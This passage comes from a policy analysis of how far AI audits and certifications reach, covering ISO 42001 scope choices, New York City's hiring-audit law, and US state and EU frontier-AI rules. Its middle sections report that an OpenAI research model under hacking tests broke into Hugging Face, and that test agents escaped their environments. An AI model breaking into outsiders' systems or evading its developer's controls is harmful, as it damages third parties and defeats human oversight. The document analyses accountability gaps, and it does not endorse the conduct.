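*Information technology* (2023), the standard published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes with which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess its AI risks, choose controls to reduce them, and audit itself. It must consider harm to individuals and societies as well as to itself, including harm from foreseeable misuse.

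Under the standard, an organisation writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own managers approve whatever risk remains. If two developers tested equally dangerous models, and one shelved its model while the other released it, both could conform to the standard as long as each followed its own process. An assessor can object to a process that gives inconsistent results or leaves out harm to society, but the standard sets no level of safety that a model must reach.

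Company announcements sometimes blur the difference between certifying a company's process and certifying its models. Google's *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024) states that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says that customers show a commitment to AI "developed responsibly" by using Microsoft's certified services. Anthropic (2025) announced certification "for responsible AI" but then described the certificate more accurately, as validation of a framework for identifying and reducing risks. A sound process is some evidence of responsible development, but certifying the process does not certify Gemini or any other model.

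### Choosing a scope and a role

Clause 4.3 of both ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its management system, but only ISO 27001 requires it to consider interfaces and dependencies when doing so. An ISO 42001 assessor who wants to ask about a training cluster outside the scope therefore has one fewer requirement to cite. This may matter little in practice, because the risk assessment should reveal important dependencies anyway.

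The definitions also make it easy to certify part of a company. If the management system covers only part of a larger entity, "organization" means only that part, and "top management" means the people who direct that part. The standard requires top management to show leadership and commitment, so if a certificate covers one chatbot, the head of the chatbot division could meet this requirement instead of the chief executive.

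The organisation must also determine its role in relation to its AI systems. A producer designs, develops, tests or deploys AI; a provider offers products or services that use it; and a customer uses those products or services. One company can have several roles, and ISO/IEC notes that roles can affect which requirements and controls apply. Larkfield, for instance, would be a producer when it trains its fraud model, a provider when it sells fraud checks to shops, and a customer when its staff use a rented chatbot. If it declared only the provider role, its assessor would have less reason to look at how it trained the fraud model.

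The British certifier ISOQAR, in its *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis*, advises clients to include their role, activities, boundaries and a reference to the Statement of Applicability in the scope statement. One of its sample statements covers a single platform for checking sales and marketing data, used only by certain managers. A certificate that narrow is legitimate and might be useful, but it would reveal almost nothing about the company's other AI.

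A company can also choose a broad scope. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, says the scope may include systems still in development or testing. A developer that wanted an assessor to examine how it handles unreleased models could therefore include them, but clause 4.3 does not require this.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*), adds AI rules to the general ones for certifiers. It came out in July 2025, after Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had announced their first ISO 42001 certificates.

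ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to meet a client before the audit to work out the scope and check that the client is ready. The certifier may not recommend specific solutions or do the client's internal audits. These limits protect the certifier's independence, but they also mean that it is not the certifier's job to design a better scope for the client.

ISOQAR's guide quotes a rule that seems to come from a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, since its clause number differs from the published one. The rule requires certifiers to ensure that the client's risk assessment reflects its activities and extends to the boundaries of the certified scope, and to confirm that the client's scope document and Statement of Applicability reflect this. This should catch a company that certifies a chatbot but assesses the risks of only half of it, though it might not catch one that certifies only the chatbot and leaves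 the cluster that trains the next model out of scope. The equivalent rule for ISO 27001, described earlier, at least requires certifiers to look at interfaces with services partly outside the scope.

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about confidential material. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier cannot adequately audit the management system without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. This rule matters a lot for AI developers because much of what an assessor would want to see is a trade secret. But the certifier judges what is adequate for the scope it has been given, so a narrower scope requires access to less secret material.

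The competence rules may also favour narrow scopes, because a certifier that followed them strictly might have trouble finding a team for a scope that included frontier research. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including or alongside at least one year related to AI systems. The team as a whole must have the knowledge to cover the scope. One year of AI experience may be enough to understand how a company manages a customer service chatbot, but it is little preparation for judging how a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, handles a large training run. Until the end of 2027, auditors can qualify to lead a team by taking part in three ISO 27001 audits instead of three ISO 42001 audits.

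### What the companies have published

The table compares six companies' ISO 42001 certifications as described in their own public statements and in press reports. The certificates themselves may be more specific. "Not stated" means that these descriptions do not mention the item, which the certificate may or may not include.

| Company | Business products | Consumer products | Model training | Internal deployment | Unreleased models |
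|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named | Named | "Models" named, training not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | Named | Gemini app named, account types unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Named | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | Named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
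| IBM | Granite models named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the six descriptions explicitly includes or excludes internal deployment or unreleased models. The companies wrote them mainly for customers, who want to know about the product they are buying, so the omission may not be significant.

OpenAI's description of its scope is the broadest. Its *Security & privacy* displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge, describes the scope as "consumer and business AI products and models", and declares two roles, producer and provider. It does not name the certifier or give a date. It is unclear whether "consumer and business" applies to the models as well as the products. If it does, research models that OpenAI never sells may be outside the scope. If it doesn't, the scope could include every model the company has. The producer role does not settle this, because it describes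 what OpenAI does with its AI systems, not which systems are in scope.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, lists eight enterprise products against three audit programmes: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. Six of the products are in scope for all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer service agents, are in scope for two. The list has no column for ISO 42001, but it need not include every programme, so the omission is compatible with OpenAI's ISO 42001 badge. The lack of a row for consumer ChatGPT is weak evidence about that product, because the list covers only enterprise and government products.

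The scope of OpenAI's certifications and compliance claims varies a lot between standards, which a row of badges on a web page does not show. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where the company shares compliance documents, describes an ISO 27001 certificate for the API (the interface through which developers use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. That description does not mention the consumer service. OpenAI also reports PCI DSS compliance for the parts of ChatGPT that support payments. Someone who buys something through ChatGPT could therefore be using payment components covered by PCI DSS and a chatbot that OpenAI lists under ISO 42001.

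Anthropic's help page on certifications covers commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and lists ISO 42001, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It directs readers to a different page for the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), so the list doesn't show whether those plans are certified. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its ISO 42001 certification names Schellman as the certifier and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate, but names no products or models. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the company under ISO 42001.

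Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. Both consumers and businesses use the app, but Google's 2024 announcement lists only Workspace editions under availability, which may just describe who was getting the update. Google Cloud directs readers to a public register, IAF CertSearch, for the certificate, which is better than asking them to contact a salesperson.

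Microsoft has widened its certification over time. Its first certificate, in March 2025, covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat service, and Microsoft named the firm Mastermind as the certifier. In July 2025, Microsoft announced certification for Security Copilot and for Foundry Models, a service through which customers use AI models. By May 2026, eight products were certified, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish news report. They include Copilot Health and GitHub Copilot, which both individuals and companies can buy. The general Copilot chatbot for consumers is not among those named. This growth is some evidence that companies start with a narrow scope and widen it, which the model of Larkfield's incentives gave no reason to expect.

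Amazon's cloud business, AWS, named four services when it announced its ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024. The best known is Bedrock, which offers customers a choice of AI models. AWS also provides the clearest example of a stated exclusion, although for its other ISO certificates. *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, the AWS list for those certificates, treats every feature of a listed service as in scope unless AWS specifically excludes it. A short note next to Bedrock excludes the Bedrock Marketplace, which keeps customers from assuming that everything with Bedrock in its name is covered.

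IBM's certificate is unusual because it is tied to a family of models. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, describes it as covering the management system for IBM's Granite language models. As with Gemini, certification of the management system doesn't mean that the models have passed a safety test, but buyers do know which models the certified processes apply to.

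### An internal model and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its computers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had broken in while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

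OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributes the intrusion primarily to "a highly capable, internal-only research model", which OpenAI was testing with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The intrusion shows that a model can do serious harm to outsiders before any customer has used it, which matters for certificates that cover only products. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, so this incident does not show that its SOC 2 report misled businesses that read it to find out whether their data was safe. The harm fell mainly on Hugging Face, which a report about OpenAI's enterprise products was never meant to protect from OpenAI's research. In the earlier model of scope, a company had little commercial reason to certify a system that nobody buys.

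It is unknown whether the research model was within OpenAI's ISO 42001 scope. That depends on what "products and models" covers and on whether the certificate was in force in July, which OpenAI's undated statement does not establish. Axios reports that OpenAI at first described the second model as "pre-release", which would suggest it was on its way to becoming a product. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had never intended to release the model publicly. A scope limited to products might include a pre-release model but exclude one never intended for release, even though the two could be equally dangerous during testing.

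A wider certificate might have helped, but no source shows that it would have prevented the intrusion. If internal testing had been in scope, the assessor would have had to look at how OpenAI assessed its risks, and might have asked why models under test had weaker safeguards than models on sale. OpenAI might then have changed its practice. But it could reasonably have answered that testers need to see what a model can do without the safeguards. An assessor who accepted that answer would have had to judge whether the test environment was secure enough, and a management system audit is not designed to find unknown flaws in a test environment. A competent audit that covered the research model might therefore still not have prevented the intrusion.

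The incident therefore isn't an established case of a loophole as defined earlier. The risk was material, but nobody has shown that the certificate excluded it or that anyone was relying on the certificate to cover it. Anthropic said in its announcement that it hopes certification will reassure "our partners and the public", and other developers presumably hope the same. If members of the public took such a certificate as evidence about a developer's internal research, and that research was out of scope, the case would meet both parts of the definition.

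### Certified products that run on other firms' models

Many companies sell AI products without training the models inside them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot now uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude as an option. In 2026, Copilot's auditor found no failures to meet the standard. The audit covered Microsoft's management of Copilot, but not how OpenAI trained GPT-5 or how Anthropic trained Claude.

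The ISO 42001 audit does include supplier management, and Microsoft puts outside model providers through security and privacy reviews before it uses their models. Microsoft can also test a model's outputs, restrict what the model can do inside Copilot, and turn it off. Similarly, when the shelving manufacturer outsources its metal coating, the auditor judges the manufacturer's control over the supplier. But the manufacturer can scratch the coating to see whether it comes off, whereas nobody can yet test a large model so thoroughly that the way its developer trained it stops mattering. A security and privacy review also may not cover dangerous behaviour at all.

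Microsoft's certification for Foundry Models covers the company's management system for offering and governing those models. The announcement says the certification applies to Foundry Models "including Azure OpenAI models", which a reader could easily take to mean that an assessor has certified OpenAI's models. *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) is more helpful, because the published scope for ServiceNow, a business software company, makes clear that the certified features use other firms' models as well as its own.

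AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* warns customers that using a certified AWS service does not make them certified. Microsoft likewise tells customers that they need their own assessor for their own controls. The same reasoning applies to suppliers, so a certificate for Copilot does not certify OpenAI.

It would be wasteful for every company that uses GPT-5 to send its own auditors to OpenAI, and OpenAI probably wouldn't admit them all. It makes more sense for the developer to get its own certificate, which all its customers can read. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have one. The buyer of a product like Copilot can then rely on two certificates, but together they may not cover everything that matters. Suppose Larkfield builds a customer service assistant on a rented model and gets the assistant certified. Its certificate covers the testing and monitoring it does itself. If the developer's certificate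 covers only the service that delivers the model, neither certificate covers training, the most important stage, even if both scope statements are accurate and both companies passed honestly.

The model can also change while the product's certificate stays the same. Between Copilot's first certification in March 2025 and the 2026 audit, Microsoft changed the default model and added models from a second developer. A good management system has procedures for such changes, and Copilot's auditor reviewed the system again a year later. But a customer would not have learned from the 2025 certificate which model Copilot was using that autumn.

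### What outsiders cannot find out

Some of the missing information is available on request. Microsoft keeps its certificate and audit report on its Service Trust Portal, and OpenAI offers its latest SOC 2 report to users who log in. A corporate customer can probably find out whether consumer accounts are in scope. A member of the public, or a company like Hugging Face that might be harmed by a model it has never bought, may find this harder.

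Even the full scope statement would not show which controls apply to each AI system. ISO 42001 lets an organisation exclude a control, either entirely or for specific AI systems, if it justifies the exclusion. A research model could therefore be in scope but exempt from a control that applies to the company's products. Only the Statement of Applicability, or the documents behind it, would show this. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the Statement it is based on, but does not require the company to publish the Statement.

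Outsiders also cannot tell much from a clean result. AWS reported no findings from its November 2025 audit, and Copilot had none for the second time in a row. These results could mean that the companies manage AI well, that the standard is easy to meet, or that the assessors looked at the easier parts. Outsiders would need the assessor's own records to tell which, as they do after a breach.

Material that the assessor was not shown is the hardest thing to discover. A client must tell the certifier which material it will withhold, and the certifier may decide that it can do the assessment without that material. ISO/IEC does not list this decision among the items it adds to the certificate. Two developers could therefore publish identical scope statements even if one gave its auditors full access to its training records and the other withheld them.

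## AI audit laws and who decides which systems they reach

A developer seeking a voluntary certificate can choose which systems to submit. A law could remove that choice by stating which systems need an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, left most of the choice with the companies it regulates, and few of them have published an audit. Newer American laws on frontier developers define their coverage in ways that are harder to dispute, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits, which start in 2028.

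### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Each year an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. It does not have to fix any disparity, although a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law.

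New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

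Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool, not on what the tool does. Suppose Larkfield and a rival rent the same CV-scoring program. Larkfield interviews the twenty highest-scoring applicants, while the rival gives the score the same weight as experience and references. Only Larkfield needs an audit. Applicants cannot see how either employer weighs the score, and the rival's managers may not know how much their recruiters rely on it in practice.

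*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that even for a covered tool, the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process, or part of that process. An audit of the tool alone would miss recruiters who follow its low scores for some groups and ignore them for others.

### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that then had jobs open in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

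The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant work. It also included employers that an earlier pilot had found publishing audits, which probably raised the rate. But students who did not apply for jobs could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The study cannot establish that the 5% rate reflects mass disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool at all, or may use one in a way the law does not cover. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law without knowing whether the law applied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

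The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covered, which nobody knows. Assuming that every employer that posted an audit was required to, about half of the covered employers complied if the law covered a tenth of the 267, but only about a tenth complied if it covered half. That assumption is doubtful, because one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

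When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may be right. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which may be good for applicants if the human recruiters are fairer than the tools.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination. Fines under the city's law come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that withholds a bad result looks the same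 as one that has no tool, so Grossman's buyers could not have drawn the right conclusion from its silence either.

The audits themselves were also incomplete. The city lets auditors leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people means little. Employers omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, and most of those were for indigenous groups. The statistical reason is sound, but as a result the public learns little from the audits about how the smallest groups are treated.

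More audits have appeared since. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. The growth shows that some employers took the law seriously, but not what share of covered tools had an audit.

### The Comptroller's review

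The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline posing as complainants, and DLA Piper reports that the helpline misrouted 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

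The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence and the data used. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells such audits, but their numbers match DLA Piper's.

All 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published an audit, so they had already accepted that the law covered them, or at least behaved as if it did. The comparison is good evidence that the department checked audits badly, but it provides no evidence about employers that wrongly decided the law did not cover them.

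The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. An applicant who never learns that a program scored her CV won't know to complain, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

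Wright and colleagues would define coverage by what the tool does. Any program that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and all audits would go into one public collection. Outsiders could then check coverage by finding out what software a company rents. A drawback is that employers would lose the incentive they have under the present rule to rely less on automated scores, because they would need an audit either way.

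### Size tests for frontier developers

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law's scope depends on size instead of use. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

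New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The three laws share definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) also finds them very similar apart from the Illinois audit. In September 2026, California added a different kind of law, SB 813, which sets up a system of approved auditors.

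| Question | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | From 1 January 2027, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 |
| Which developers? | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same | Any that choose an audit |
| Which models? | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Any |
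| Does internal use count? | Yes, in the safety framework and confidential summaries | Yes, and the audit covers both | Not specified |
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | No | Yes, every year | No |
| Who fixes the audit's scope? | No audit | The statute, applied to a framework the developer writes | Not specified |
| Who sees the audit? | No audit | The public and the state, with redactions | No duty to publish |

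A developer can't escape these size tests by describing its use of a model differently, as an employer can under New York City's Local Law 144. Revenue is usually easy to check. The number of training operations is harder to check because only the developer has the full records, but its hardware and the length of the training run limit how far it could plausibly understate the number. California's legislature recognized this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Local Law 144 has no similar requirement.

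Size is still only a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model may be far more capable than others trained with the same number of operations. The definition counts operations that a developer adds to "a preceding foundation model", but a newly trained imitator is arguably not a modified version of any earlier model. A well-funded laboratory could also train a model above the threshold and avoid most of the duties because it has no revenue yet. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information when it released the model.

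### How the American laws treat internal models

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party". A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use. The definition also excludes giving outsiders access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Illinois adds "researching" to that exclusion.

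But these laws do cover internal models. Both states require a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". By contrast, none of the six descriptions of ISO 42001 certificates in the previous section mentioned internal use.

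The public learns little about how a developer applies these procedures to a particular internal model. The developer sends the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it proposes. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public transparency reports with the EU's system, in which developers make similar disclosures to regulators. For internal models, California's system is much closer to the EU's than that comparison suggests.

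The definition of catastrophic risk sets another limit. It includes only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Incident reports have a similar threshold. If a model under test broke into another company's computers, injured nobody and did a few million dollars of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall below the reporting threshold, even though the model that caused it was covered.

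### The Illinois audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first American law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, if that is later. DLA Piper describes them as audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, more narrowly requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", so an auditor can complete the work without testing a model.

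The section requires the developer to write, publish and follow the framework, publish transparency reports, and send summaries of internal risk to the state. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models and their internal use, so the developer can't limit the audit to its chatbot. Clause 4.3 of ISO 42001 leaves that choice to the company.

The developer still has a lot of influence over what the auditor checks, because it writes the framework. It chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous and the safeguards that apply above them. If a developer promises to test every internal model for hacking ability each month, its auditor can find that it missed a month, but a developer that promises to test only "when appropriate" will seldom fail its audit. A vague framework could protect a developer much as a narrow scope does, except that the framework is public and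 critics can point out what is missing.

The audit also has a gap that may be accidental. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section of the act, so the auditor does not have to check it. Yet the act lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of both risk assessment and "critical safety incident reporting". Legislators apparently wanted auditors to cover incident reports, or thought they already did.

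The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits seem reasonable for material that could help someone steal or misuse a model. But the act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, and the developer selects and pays the auditor. The developer may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

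Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as that is safe. The state receives the same redacted version. The report must describe the auditor's method and "the nature of the information reviewed", but it need not list which models the auditor examined or left out. A reader might therefore be unable to tell whether the auditor looked at every frontier model or only at two that the developer suggested.

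### California's approved auditors

The two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 expressly does not require a developer "to undergo a covered AI audit" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) nevertheless refers to "California's new audit requirements".

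Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether each organisation can assess the risks of "an AI system or model in operation". A model still in training is arguably not in operation, so the agency might approve an organisation that has not shown it can assess such models. The statute defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls "necessary for compliance with state law", but it does not specify which of a developer's systems an audit must include.

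A voluntary audit under SB 813 can help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's having met an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The statute does not state that the audit must have covered the system that caused the harm. A sensible judge would ask whether it did, but before any lawsuit the developer would still have a reason to commission a narrow audit.

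The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling covered audits. The legislature's digest of the bill, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mostly lists the auditor's duties, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and signing a statement that the audit followed the law. These rules should make it harder to buy a favourable opinion, but a fully independent auditor can still write an honest report on the wrong system. Virginia may follow California, since its legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

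### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two separate systems of coverage. The one for applications of AI lists sensitive uses and treats them as "high-risk" by default. One listed use is screening job applicants, so the Act covers much of the same software as Local Law 144. After a postponement this year, the main duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human's assessment. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies. The test resembles New York City's, and a company could misuse it in the same way by claiming that humans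 make the decisions.

The EU law differs from New York's in three important ways. First, the provider that sells the tool decides whether it is high-risk, so two employers renting the same CV scorer will usually get the same answer. Second, the provider must document its reasoning before the sale and show it to a national authority on request, and the authority can overrule it. Third, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that scores applicants on their likely performance almost certainly profiles them, so the exemption should not be available to the tools that caused most of the problems in New York.

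For hiring tools and most other listed high-risk uses, however, the provider checks its own conformity, without an outside audit. The Act is stricter than Local Law 144 about who is covered but less strict about who does the checking.

### Whether the EU Act covers testing before release

For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test. Providers of such models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But the duties generally apply only if the provider places the model on the European market. According to a recital to the Act, a provider's own model does not count as placed on the market when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect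 people's rights.

The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and any "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer testing an unreleased model's hacking skills can therefore argue that the Act does not cover the test.

The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. If development never counted, that word would have little purpose. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption, and an agent that reaches another company's computers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory test does not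 fit that definition well.

The better reading seems to be that the exemption applies to a model the developer never meant to release. That reading is harder to defend when the test includes a model already on sale, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion, because that model is being tested after its release.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, signatories should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which includes looking for dangerous abilities during development. But the code helps companies meet duties that the Act already imposes, and it can't extend the Act to research models that the Act exempts.

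The Commission may soon have to take a position on what the research exemption covers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. A formal decision would at least establish how the Commission interprets the exemption, and a court could then rule on that interpretation.

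### Why lawmakers kept coverage narrow

These gaps are mostly deliberate. According to SB 53's findings, the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, safety staff and auditors over billions in sales, while the same work might take up much of a start-up's budget. Even so, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists TechNet, a technology trade group, among the organisations that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

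The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from the smaller companies it exempted "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a size threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the threshold is a way of limiting costs rather than a judgement that smaller models are safe.

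The research exemptions have a different purpose, which the EU Act's recitals describe as supporting innovation and respecting the freedom of science. The exemptions can also be defended on safety grounds, because developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them. If lending an unreleased model to outside testers triggered the same duties as selling it, some developers would lend fewer models, which might make the public less safe. This is a good reason not to treat a test as a product launch, but a weaker reason to exempt the security of the test itself, since researchers can still study an agent that is kept inside its test environment.

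Lawmakers also had little experience to go on. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the paper, SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, so that later laws can be better informed. The paper treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to get right. Informing later laws this way depends on the state learning about the systems it has not covered, but exempt developers have little duty to disclose information about them.

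## Rules in other fields that limit what can be left out

Lawmakers had little experience of auditing AI, but other fields have dealt for decades with companies that submit only part of their business to an outside check. Their methods range from software that compares an auditor's letter with a public list to accounting tests for what belongs to a company.

### Symantec's unaudited partners

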